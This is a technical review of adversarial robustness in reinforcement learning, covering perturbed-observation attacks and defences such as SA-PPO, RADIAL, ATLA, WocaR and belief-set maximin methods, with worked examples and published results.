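*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) calculates, without using a planner, the physical effort that each perception error would require. For a missed object, this is the hardest braking needed to avoid it. For a phantom object, it is the total speed lost to unnecessary braking. On two driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. One detector produced fewer phantom cars than another (36,239 compared with 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have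 caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total. The method still overstates the danger, because its collision test ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on one dataset were not in the vehicle's path.

All of these scores come from recorded drives, in which the car's mistakes never affect the next image. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared complete driving systems' scores on recorded scenes with their results when driving in a simulator. Earlier work had found no reliable relation between simple measures of distance from the recorded path and driving performance. A newer score that includes collisions and progress ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the simulator did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but only eight systems had complete results. The paper suggests that small deviations compounding over time may explain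 the remaining differences.

A planner can also direct perception while the car is driving. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first run a detector on a low-resolution image. They then insert hypothetical objects at many locations and record where one would change the planner's braking decision. They rerun the detector at higher resolution only on those areas and on the detected objects responsible for the current decision. On three datasets, this gave the same braking decision as processing the whole frame at the higher resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, with about a quarter of the pixels. When the low-resolution detector had missed the object that mattered most, the method agreed with the full-frame decision 13 to 17 percentage points more often than a detector that used slightly more pixels at a uniform resolution.

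The braking system also controlled a car on 155 simulated routes, three times each. It braked hard unnecessarily 3.07 times per drive, down from 3.97 when it processed the whole frame. Preventable collisions fell from 1.1% to 0.4% of drives, a difference of only about three collisions in 465 drives.

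## Training policies to withstand perturbed observations

A simple way to make a policy more robust is to adapt adversarial training from image classification by perturbing the agent's observations while it learns, without changing the learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 on simulated robots, training PPO agents with attacks on half or all of their steps. They compared these agents with ordinary PPO and their own method, SA-PPO, which adds a penalty to the training objective instead of attacking the training episodes. Each cell gives the clean return, followed by the lowest mean return under any of five attacks.

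| Robot | Budget | Ordinary PPO | Half of steps attacked | All steps attacked | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 733 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The agents trained under attack could hardly move, even with true observations. Training under attack also hurt performance in Pong, though less severely. An ordinary DQN scored 21 without an attack and −21 under an attack with a budget of 1/255. A DQN trained with half its frames attacked scored 10 without an attack and −21 with one. SA-DQN, which applies Zhang and colleagues' method to DQN, scored 21 in both cases.

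### Why the copy failed

An attacked training image keeps its label, so a classifier is still trained on the correct answer, however wrong its prediction was. A policy gets only the reward that follows its own action, and an attack can make that reward very rare. Suppose a robot learning by trial and error earns its first reward only after 20 correct steps in a row. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it reaches the reward in 12% of episodes. If an attack lowers the 90% to 60%, it reaches the reward about once in 27,000 episodes. The other episodes all earn zero reward, so training can't distinguish the better ones from the worse.

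An attack also changes which data the agent collects. If an attack makes a hopping robot fall on its second step, the robot gets no practice at the third. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* two reasons why few defences existed for agents: the training set keeps changing, and the agent has to work out which earlier actions caused a later reward. False observations make the second problem harder, because an action that was right for what the agent saw can be followed by a crash.

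These explanations are plausible, but the 2020 experiment is weak evidence for them. Its PPO agents trained against the attack that minimises V at the false observation. Zhang and colleagues consider this attack badly aimed, and it barely affected a fully trained Walker2d agent, yet the agents that trained against it scored −11 or below. The attack's strength against a competent policy therefore can't explain the collapse. The attack may do more harm early in training, or the settings may have been poor.

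A 2021 retest suggests that the settings caused the earlier collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents in each setup and reported the one with median robustness. On Hopper, adversarial training gave a clean return of 2,755 and a return of 291 under the worst attack, compared with 3,167 and 636 for ordinary PPO. On Walker2d, it gave 4,058 and 733, compared with 4,472 and 1,086. These agents had learned to move, so the total collapse does not always happen, but they were less robust than agents with no defence. On Ant and HalfCheetah, adversarially trained agents were somewhat more robust than ordinary PPO, though still far less robust than SA-PPO. In both experiments, training against a weak attack gave little protection from strong ones.

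### Penalising changes in the action

SA-PPO keeps the learning signal because the agent learns its task from episodes with unperturbed observations. At each update, the algorithm searches the perturbation set around each state the agent has just visited for the observation that changes the action most. It then adjusts the network to improve the usual PPO objective while reducing those changes.

PPO's policy for a robot is usually a normal distribution over actions, with a mean μ that depends on the observation and a standard deviation σ that doesn't. For a single action coordinate, the penalty is

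½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of [ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) / σ ]²

If the action has several coordinates, such as the torques at different joints, the penalty sums their squared terms. If σ is 0.5 and a perturbation can shift the mean action by 0.2, that state contributes 0.08 to the penalty. If σ is 0.1, the same shift contributes 2, because it now moves the mean action by two standard deviations. A weight κ sets how much the penalty counts against the ordinary objective.

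A plain gradient search cannot move away from the true observation, because the penalty for a state is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is therefore also zero. One version of SA-PPO, which produced the figures in the table above, adds random noise to each search step. Another skips the search and uses convex relaxation to compute an upper limit on the penalty over the whole perturbation set.

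Methods for training classifiers had already penalised the difference between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues connected such a penalty to the return through their bound on the return lost under attack.

For SA-DQN, where the network's preferred action a* serves as the label, the penalty for each state is

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

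where c is the required lead. In BankHeist, this penalty raised the return under attack from 56 to 1,232, while the clean return fell from 1,308 to 1,235. In Freeway, the return under attack rose from 0 to 30 and the clean return fell from 34 to 30.

Both penalties count an action change equally whether it wastes a step or ends the episode. They also don't make the agent choose a safer route, so a policy that walks along a cliff edge can satisfy them if its actions change little when its observations are perturbed. Strengthening the penalty does not solve this. When Zhang and colleagues raised κ to 1 on Hopper in 2021, the clean return fell to 1,436, and no setting of κ made the agent as robust as their new method did. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO had a clean return of 3,632, about half that of ordinary PPO.

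### Losses built from output bounds

Oikarinen and colleagues' method, RADIAL, takes into account how serious a mistake would be. It starts from interval bound propagation, a technique for proving that a classifier's answer cannot change. The technique passes a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit multiplies one input by 2 and subtracts another. If the first input is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, this gives a lower limit Q̲ and an upper limit Q̄ for each action's estimated value under any permitted perturbation. The true range may be narrower, because the calculation assumes that every unit can reach its extreme at once.

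For DQN, the extra loss compares the action taken, a, with every other action y:

Σᵧ [Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)]₊ · [Q̄(s, y) − Q̲(s, a) + η]₊

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second factor measures how far the ranges of the two actions overlap, plus a safety margin η equal to half the difference between their values. The first factor weights the overlap by that difference.

Suppose the action taken has an estimated value of 10, and perturbations can move any estimate by up to 2.

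| Value of the other action | Overlap | Overlap with margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

A perturbation can more easily make the policy choose the action worth 9.8, but that mistake would reduce the return very little, so that action's loss is about a tenth of the other's. SA-DQN's penalty, computed from the same ranges, would fall mostly on the action worth 9.8.

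For PPO, RADIAL replaces each action's probability with its least favourable value under perturbation. Training then raises the lowest possible probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the highest possible probability of actions that did worse. The method still relies on the agent's value estimates or on advantages from ordinary episodes, so it can be wrong about which mistakes do the most harm when an attack continues.

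RADIAL agents trained at a budget of 1/255 also resisted larger perturbations. In Pong, under a PGD attack of 5/255, RADIAL's DQN agent scored 21, while SA-DQN scored −19.75. In RoadRunner, also at 5/255, RADIAL's agent scored 23,820 and SA-DQN scored 3,350, compared with about 45,000 for both without an attack. RADIAL's agent took 17 hours to train, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

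Oikarinen and colleagues also trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of three ProcGen games, which generate new levels automatically, and tested them on the full range of levels. In FruitBot, a PGD attack of 5/255 reduced ordinary PPO's return from 26.1 to 8.5 but RADIAL's only from 26.1 to 25.8, so the protection extended beyond the training levels. In Jumper, however, RADIAL had a lower return than ordinary PPO on the training levels without an attack (6.6 compared with 8.7).

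The attacks in these tests tried only to change the agent's action and did not search for the most harmful change. In several tests, the return even rose slightly under attack. On HalfCheetah, too, relying on a single budget would be misleading. At a budget of 0.075, ordinary PPO had a higher return (5,179) than RADIAL (4,480) and SA-PPO (4,178), but at 0.15 its return was much lower (1,484, against 4,009 for RADIAL and 4,173 for SA-PPO).

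### Training against a learned adversary

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues returned to training under attack, this time with an adversary that plans ahead. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the agent on the observations it produces, and update the agent with PPO to raise the return.
2. Hold the agent fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary with PPO to lower the return.

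Like Mądry and colleagues' training formula, this method trains against an adversary, but the adversary learns from whole episodes instead of attacking one input at a time. The adversary can therefore find a sequence of small observation errors that together make the agent fail, and the agent can learn to act in ways that avoid that failure.

The agent still gets a learning signal under such a strong attack, and one likely reason is that the adversary also starts out untrained and improves alongside it. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded some of the agents more for exploring, and trained for 5 million steps on three of the robots, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

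ATLA alone was not clearly better than SA-PPO's penalty. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but their table shows SA-PPO ahead on all four robots in worst return under attack. On Ant, SA-PPO scored 2,511 and ATLA 33. Combining ATLA with a similar penalty and a network with memory of past observations gave the best results. Under the strongest attacks then available, this combination reached 3,765 on Ant and 4,806 on HalfCheetah, and its return on HalfCheetah without an attack was 6,157. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and the learned adversary exposes weaknesses in the policy's plan.

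Sun and colleagues then replaced the adversary in ATLA with their own learned attack, PA-AD, and called the new method PA-ATLA. They also tested the older agents against PA-AD. Each cell gives the clean return, followed by the lowest mean return under any of five attacks. "ATLA" is the combined version with the penalty and memory.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
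| Hopper | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,449 / 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 4,178 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 6,289 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −2,580 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,359 / 220 | 5,469 / 2,986 |

PA-ATLA has the highest worst return on every robot, and its clean return is close to ordinary PPO's on all but HalfCheetah. However, its agents had the advantage of training against PA-AD, the attack that did the most damage to the other robust agents. On Hopper, PA-ATLA's return was 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary, so some of its robustness may be specific to PA-AD. The Walker2d agent also learned to hop on one leg, which Liang, Sun and colleagues took as a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker.

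### Worst-case values without an attacker

Training an adversary roughly doubles the number of environment steps and the computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which instead estimates the worst-case return from transitions the agent has already collected.

For each stored transition, WocaR first uses output bounds to find A(s′), the set of actions that some permitted perturbation could make the policy take in the next state s′. A second value network, Q̲, then learns from the target

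Y = r + γ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q̲(s′, a′)

Suppose a robot on a ledge can step forward, with a worst-case value of 6, or sideways off the ledge, with a value of −10. The policy steps forward on the true observation, but a perturbation can make it step sideways. If moving onto the ledge earns no reward and γ is 0.9, that move has a worst-case value of −9, compared with 5.4 if no perturbation could induce the sideways step. Repeating the calculation propagates this low value to earlier states, where the agent can still choose another route. Liang and colleagues proved that with the exact set A(s′), repeated updates converge to the policy's true worst-case values.

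The agent then learns to choose actions that do well on both the ordinary and the worst-case estimates. Like SA-PPO, WocaR penalizes changes of action, but it gives the penalty more weight in states where the choice of action matters more.

In an example from Liang and colleagues, two routes home are equally good without an attack, but one passes close to a bomb. A penalty on action changes does not favor either route. The worst-case value is lower for the route near the bomb, even if the agent has always passed the bomb safely, provided its data include what happens when an agent steps on a bomb.

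The output bounds come from work on classifiers, where they can also be loose. Loose bounds add actions to A(s′) that no real perturbation could induce, so the estimate is too low and the agent may avoid a safe route. Even so, WocaR's worst-case return on Walker2d was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, with about half the training samples and running time. Its agent lowered its body to keep its balance instead of hopping.

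Li and colleagues' method, CAR-DQN, also uses no learned adversary, but it targets errors in the value estimates. Because a small average error does not guarantee robustness, CAR-DQN finds the observation in the perturbation set whose value estimate is furthest from the learning target, and trains the network to reduce that error. This is again Mądry and colleagues' formula, with a numerical target in place of the label.

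SA-DQN uses the network's own preferred action as the label, so it stabilises a wrong preference as readily as a right one. CAR-DQN's target instead includes the reward the agent received, which can correct a wrong preference over time. A related method, CAR-PPO, applies the same idea to policies that output action probabilities, by controlling the largest error across states instead of the average.

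CAR-DQN's Atari agents lost almost nothing to small pixel perturbations, but SHIFT's realistic false frames still defeated them.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

All these methods need a perturbation budget, and the right one may vary within an episode. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attack can hide nearly everything from the agent and still leave it time to recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. If there is another route, strong attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to take it. If the bridge is the only route, the attack has to be weak enough for the agent to cross, or the agent will learn nothing about the other side.

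They therefore limit an attack by its effect on the return. For each state and action, the best policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn at least

worst-case value + α × (clean value − worst-case value)

where both values assume the best possible policy for those conditions. If the clean value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave 68 attainable. The share α applies to the gap between the two values, so α = 0.6 can leave more than 60% of the clean return.

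The choice of α also determines how much clean value the agent should give up for safety. When the attainable values are close to this limit, the agent should switch to a safer route if doing so raises the worst-case value by more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in clean value. Suppose going around the bridge lowers the clean value by 10 points. With α = 0.6, the agent should go around if that raises the worst-case value by more than 15 points, while with α = 0.3, a gain of 4.3 points is enough.

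The best policy under each attack is unknown, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. A value network is trained to predict this copy's return for different perturbation sizes. At each step, the algorithm finds the largest of 40 candidate sizes that preserves the required share of the return. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit but occasionally above it, so that the value network is also trained on strong attacks.

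Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, starting from an agent already trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions. The attack pushed each observation in the direction that most lowered the estimated value of the resulting action. They then continued training for 30 million steps with different values of α, using three random seeds for each.

Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well over a wide range of test perturbations, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one fixed perturbation size were robust mainly at that size. Training with randomly drawn sizes gave broader protection, but the agent with α = 0.6 had higher returns both with and without an attack. This supports the idea that adversarial training goes wrong partly because attack strengths are badly chosen. However, the experiments used only one robot and did not include SA-PPO, ATLA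 or WocaR in the comparison.

### Comparing defences in 2026

The returns published between 2020 and 2022 show how the methods developed, but they are a poor guide to how robust the agents are because each score depends on the attacks available at the time. For the convex relaxation version of SA-PPO's Hopper agent, the lowest measured return was 1,224 in 2020, 1,076 after Zhang and colleagues introduced their learned adversary, and 856 under PA-AD. RADIAL was tested on the robots with a weaker attack than PA-ATLA was, so comparing their scores directly would favour RADIAL.

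A common benchmark could settle such comparisons. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides shared software for testing agents, attacks and defences, and reports 192 combinations of them. So far, it covers only defences that process the observation just before it reaches a trained policy. It cannot yet show which training method is best, because it does not include SA-PPO, RADIAL, ATLA, WocaR or CAR-DQN and leaves adversarial training to future work.

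The scores show how much a defence's value depends on the task. The agents landed a simulated spacecraft (LunarLander) or drove on a motorway (Highway). Each score is the return averaged over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the clean return, so 1 means no loss. Smoothing averages the last three observations, feature squeezing rounds each reading to one of 16 levels, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted.

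| Agent and task | Attack | No defence | Smoothing | Feature squeezing | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, LunarLander | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| SAC, LunarLander | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| DQN, Highway | FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| SAC, Highway | FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.987 | 0.153 |

Smoothing recovered much of the return that the SAC agent lost to the PGD attack in LunarLander. On the motorway, the attack did not harm the SAC agent, but smoothing nearly halved its return. Smoothing may have done this by delaying the agent's information about other cars. If a car moves at a steady speed, the average of its last three positions is where it was one step ago. Mohan and colleagues describe smoothing as consistently strong, which fits their LunarLander results much better than this motorway result. The detector did more harm than the attack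 in three of the four rows.

The attacks were also fairly easy to defend against. FGSM and PGD used only the policy's gradients, so they did not account for the defence, which smoothed the observation after it was perturbed. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could perturb the observation in the same direction for three steps, so that averaging would not cancel the perturbation. The benchmark also had no learned adversary, although learned adversaries did the most damage to robots trained with SA-PPO and ATLA.

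## Using memory to infer the true state

Smoothing, one of the defences in the benchmark above, treats past observations as if the agent had not moved between them. But an agent knows which actions it took. If it also knows how those actions change the state, it can work out which states it might be in now and check the next observation against them, which a classifier given unrelated images cannot do.

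### Tracking the possible states

The belief set M contains every true state that is still consistent with what the agent has observed and done. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, built a defence around it. When an observation ŝ arrives, the agent keeps only the states that could have produced it:

M′ = M ∩ { s : ŝ in B(s) }

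After taking action a, it replaces those states with every state that could follow:

M = { s′ : p(s′ | m, a) > 0 for some m in M′ }

Without knowing the adversary's rule, the agent can't calculate a probability for each state, as it would in a POMDP. It can only list what is possible, and then apply the maximin rule:

a = argmaxₐ min over m in M′ of Q(m, a)

For each action, the agent finds the lowest value over the candidate states, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Averaging over the candidates would be less cautious because, as Venkatesh and colleagues point out, it would mix one dangerous candidate with several harmless ones, even though the adversary can attack exactly when the dangerous one is the true state.

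Suppose a robot is in a passage of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a wall at each end. A charger is below cell 4, open stairwells are below cells 3 and 5, and a wall is below cells 1 and 2. The robot can step left, right or down, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 10, falling down a stairwell gives −10, and either one ends the episode. Every other step gives −1, and rewards are not discounted. The sensor may report the robot's true cell or one next to it in the passage.

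The robot starts in cell 2, and the adversary reports cells 3, 4 and 3. The left, right and down columns give each action's lowest value over the cells the robot could still be in.

| Step | True cell | Reading | Possible before reading | Possible after reading | Left | Right | Down | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 8 | −10 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 7 | 8 | −10 | Right |
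| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4, 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | Down |

At step 2 the robot is above a stairwell, but its reading is cell 4, where stepping down would be right. A robot that treated its readings as true would step down and fall, for a return of −11. This robot steps right, because its belief set still contains cells 3 and 5. A wall blocks any move right from cell 5, so the robot must now be in cell 4 or 5. The next reading rules out cell 5, and the robot steps down onto the charger. Its return is 8, the highest possible even with true readings.

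The maximin rule would fail in this grid without memory. Every reading possible in cell 4 is also possible in cell 3 or cell 5, so a robot that judged each reading separately would never step down.

The robot can also do worse with a perfect sensor than it did under attack. If the readings are true, it walks right until it reaches cell 5, where its belief set is cells 4 and 5. Stepping left and stepping right both have a lowest value of 8. Stepping right, into the wall, would tell the robot where it is, since it would end up in cell 5 from either cell. Stepping left changes the belief set to cells 3 and 4, and the robot's next step, to the right, changes it back to 4 and 5. If the robot always breaks the tie by going left, it walks back and forth forever. The Q values don't favor stepping into the wall because they are calculated as if the robot will see its true cell from the next step on.

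The adversary lost because its errors were inconsistent. Two readings were too far right and one was too far left, and only the true position fitted all three. A constant error is much harder to rule out. Until the robot meets a wall, a sensor that always reads one cell too far right gives the same readings as a perfect sensor on a robot one cell further right.

The belief set is guaranteed to contain the true state only if B(s) and the transition probabilities are correct. If real errors exceed the assumed budget, the agent may discard the true state and then act confidently on a wrong one. Assuming a large enough budget avoids this but leaves more candidate states. Randomness in the environment also enlarges the set, because the update keeps every state that could follow, however unlikely.

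Exact sets are impractical when the state has many continuous dimensions. Sun and Zheng therefore trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to produce several guesses at the true state from past observations and actions. These guesses come with no guarantee. ATLA's recurrent policies also receive past observations, but any such inference has to be learned as part of the policy.

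On a continuous maze with a budget of 0.5, Sun and Zheng's full method had a mean return of 176 under a PGD attack. An ordinary DQN acting on a single guess from the network averaged 45.7, and the maximin rule without the network averaged −71. These gaps are large, although the two weaker versions varied widely over the ten test episodes, with standard deviations of 134 and 91.

### Caution in learning and caution at test time

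Sun and Zheng use the maximin rule both to choose actions and to compute the learning target:

Y = r + γ maxₐ′ min over m in M of Q(m, a′)

Here M is the belief set for the next state. If the worst-case target alone made the Q function robust, a designer could train with it and then let the agent act greedily, which takes less computation. In November 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether the target alone is enough on their 5-by-5 grid, where the adversary can report a neighbouring cell.

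They trained two kinds of Q function, both on data that an agent using the maximin rule collected while under attack. The pessimistic Q function was trained on the worst-case target, and the other, PB-GT (pessimistic behaviour, greedy target), on the ordinary Q-learning target. They then tested each with the maximin rule and with greedy choice, which takes the action with the highest value in the reported cell. They repeated this for 500 random seeds.

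The table gives mean returns. The last column takes each agent's lowest return over 21 learned adversaries and a test with no attack.

| Q function | Test rule | No attack | Lowest of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7.35 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | −687 | −744 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7.45 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Maximin | −732 | −848 |

Most of the protection came from using the maximin rule to choose actions at test time. Measured by the lowest return, maximin beat greedy choice on 89.6% of seeds for the pessimistic Q function and on 76.4% for PB-GT. The worst-case training target added less, and when both Q functions used maximin, the pessimistic one did better on 65.4% of seeds. With greedy choice, the pessimistic Q function was no more robust than ordinary Q-learning.

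The win rate of 89.6% makes performance look better than the returns do. An agent with a return of −744 has wandered around 25 cells for more than 700 steps.

The maximin rule did almost as badly when the sensor worked, giving the pessimistic agent a mean return of −687. The learned values were not the main cause, because an agent that chose actions greedily with the same Q function had a median return of 7.09 with a working sensor, although some bad seeds lowered its mean to −15.

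The cause was that the belief set rarely shrank to one cell. In a log of 50 seeds, it contained 3.64 cells on average when the readings were true, and 69.7% of episodes reached the limit of 1,000 steps. Under attack, the average fell to 2.53 cells, as one would expect if false readings contradict one another. For 268 of the 500 agents, the lowest return in the test came without an attack.

Knowing the belief set also helps an adversary. The pessimistic agent with the maximin rule had a mean return of −159 against adversaries that saw only the true cell, and −435 against adversaries that could also see its belief set. Sun and Zheng left the design of such attacks as an open problem, so their results for the maze may be too favourable.

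The size of the clean loss probably owes a good deal to the tiny grid. An error of one cell leaves up to five of the 25 cells possible, and those often include a cell next to the bomb. Venkatesh and colleagues offer this explanation but did not test a larger grid. Their other two tasks support it to some extent. On the continuous floor with gold and two bombs, where the adversary can shift the reported position by half a step, the results over ten seeds were:

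| Agent | No attack | Search for the costliest action | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, greedy | 4.08 | −20.75 | −18.12 |
| Maximin with memory | 3.67 | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| Maximin without memory | −0.55 | −26.02 | −28.22 |

Here the agent nearly always coped when it had memory, but without memory it did worse than an agent with no defence. The search took the agent's actual decision rule into account, but the adversaries could not see the belief set.

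In CartPole, the maximin rule needed no retraining and did not lower the return when observations were accurate. Venkatesh and colleagues took ordinary agents whose mean return fell from 500 to 291 under random sensor errors, and added the rule with a belief set calculated from the exact equations of motion. The return then stayed at 500. In a smaller test with errors only in the pole's readings, however, doubling the allowed error from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced the lowest return to about 140. Choosing an action with the trained version of this defence took 34 times as long as greedy choice, but still only about a millisecond.

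Sun and Zheng's Atari agents also lost little without an attack, scoring 19.9 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway, compared with 21 and 34 for an ordinary DQN. But these agents are weak evidence about memory, because they don't use any. Their candidate states come from a diffusion model that cleans up the current frame. In Pong, cleaning the frame alone gave a return of 18.8 under the strongest attack tested, and adding the maximin rule raised this only to 19.3. A slightly perturbed video frame usually still identifies the true one, so the candidates are nearly alike and acting cautiously lowers the return very little, whereas on the 5-by-5 grid each false reading is also a valid reading for another cell.

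Venkatesh and colleagues suggest switching to greedy choice when the belief set is small and one action is clearly best. That would reduce the wandering, but the agent would still assign no value to stepping into a wall to find out where it is. It would have to plan over everything it might learn later to account for that benefit.

### The best policy with memory

A policy with memory can base each action on all earlier observations and actions. The adversary can use memory too, which makes the SA-MDP a game between two players who both plan ahead.

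Even with memory, an agent may have no policy that is best from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved this in September 2026 with the three-state example, in which A1 is the right action in S2 and S3 and A2 is right in S1. To be best from S3, a policy must earn the full 100 there, so it can never take A2 while it is in S3. To earn anything from S1, it must take A2 at some point, even if every report is true. Suppose it might first take A2 after n reports of S1. An adversary in S3 can also report S1 n times. The agent's record is then the same in both cases, so it might take A2 in S3 and lose reward.

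If the probabilities of the starting states are fixed, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent's equilibrium strategy also has the highest possible worst-case return for those starting probabilities.

Kaplowitz and colleagues adapted an existing solver to approximate these equilibria. The solver keeps lower and upper bounds on the game's value, explores the lines of play where the two are too far apart, and stops when the gap at the start of the game is below a chosen tolerance. On randomly generated games with four actions and ten steps, it took 2,200 seconds on one processor core. Every two extra steps multiplied the time by 20 to 30. At that rate, a 20-step game would take centuries.

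They also solved a short stretch of Freeway consisting of 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. From the game's usual start, the agent could play perfectly without looking at the screen, so false observations could not hurt it. They therefore searched for two starting positions that a perturbation could make indistinguishable, and started the game from each with probability one half. The table compares this with a small game built to show the effect of memory.

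| Setting | Freeway | Small game |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary, neither side has memory | 0.759 | 0.25 |
| Adversary, both sides have memory | 0.817 | 0 |
| No adversary | 0.857 | – |

In Freeway, giving both the agent and the adversary memory recovered about three-fifths of the value that a memoryless agent lost to the adversary. This share is uncertain because the figure for the memoryless agent is approximate.

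In the small game, memory helped the adversary more. The agent first chooses between two routes. Route A leads to S2 or S3 with equal probability, and route B leads to S1 or S2. The adversary may tell the truth or report S1 as S2, S2 as S3, or S3 as S1. An adversary that remembers the route can hide the state completely by always reporting S3 after route A and S2 after route B. The agent can then do no better than ignore the reports, which gives it a value of 0. An adversary without memory can't do this, because S2 can follow either route and it has to use the same rule for S2 after both. This leaves the agent with a value of 0.25.

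Memory can't lower the best return an agent can get against any fixed adversary, because the agent can always ignore what it remembers. Giving the adversary memory causes the fall to 0. A test against a memoryless adversary can therefore overstate an agent's robustness, whether or not the agent has memory.

The main obstacle to computing such defences is that the problem is NP-hard, as McMahan and colleagues proved, and faster software would not change that. The problem remains NP-hard when both sides are restricted to memoryless policies, because finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy for a POMDP is already NP-hard.

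Finding the best attack on an agent, with or without memory, takes polynomial time in the size of its policy. But with memory, the policy's size is the length of a table listing an action for every possible history. Five possible readings and four actions give 20 combinations per step, so there are about ten trillion histories after ten steps.

McMahan and colleagues give a polynomial-time defence for an agent that sees the true state. It works backwards from the last step of a task of fixed length. In each state, the agent calculates the attacker's best reply to each action, then picks the action that gives the agent the best outcome after that reply. This method doesn't work when observations are false, because the agent can no longer choose its action in each state separately.

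NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and some realistic cases are much easier. The solver took only about two seconds on the Freeway problem because it could merge the game's many equivalent situations.

### Detecting false observations over time

If an agent could tell when its observations were false, it could act cautiously only then. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, proposed a way to detect false observations in Atari games. They trained a network to predict the current frame from the previous frames and the agent's actions. The policy then computes action probabilities for both the predicted frame and the observed one. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the detector flags the observation, and the agent acts on the predicted frame instead.

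Comparing actions instead of pixels means small prediction errors matter only if they would change what the agent does. The earlier frames may also be perturbed, but Lin and colleagues argue that perturbations designed to mislead the policy have little effect on the predictor.

They tested DQN agents in five games with three kinds of attack, each changing a pixel by at most 0.003. In the detection tests, the adversary attacked half the steps. Their detector did better than three detectors designed for single images, and the agents kept much of their score even when a large share of steps was attacked. The comparison counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, which is fairer because missing a harmless perturbation matters little.

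But the adversary did not know about the detector, and Lin and colleagues left open how well the detector would work against one that did. The detector also depends on accurate predictions. In Pong, detection got worse as the predictor's error increased, and a street is much harder to predict than Pong. If the predictor misses a pedestrian stepping into the road, the true frame will look suspicious, and a car that acts on the predicted frame instead could hit the pedestrian.

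*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) showed that an adversary can also make its false observations consistent over time. The paper measures how detectable an attack is by comparing the distributions of whole sequences of observations and actions with and without the attack. If the two distributions are identical, no test on those sequences can do better than guessing, however much data the agent collects.

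The simplest example has two starting states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent must act based on which one it sees. An adversary that always swaps them fools the agent every time, but the rarer state then appears in two-thirds of episodes, which reveals the attack. If the adversary instead always misreports the rarer state and misreports the common one half the time, the agent sees the rarer state in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, which matches its true probability. The agent is still wrong in two-thirds of episodes and its observations contain no evidence of this, but the adversary has to report the true state in the remaining third to stay hidden.

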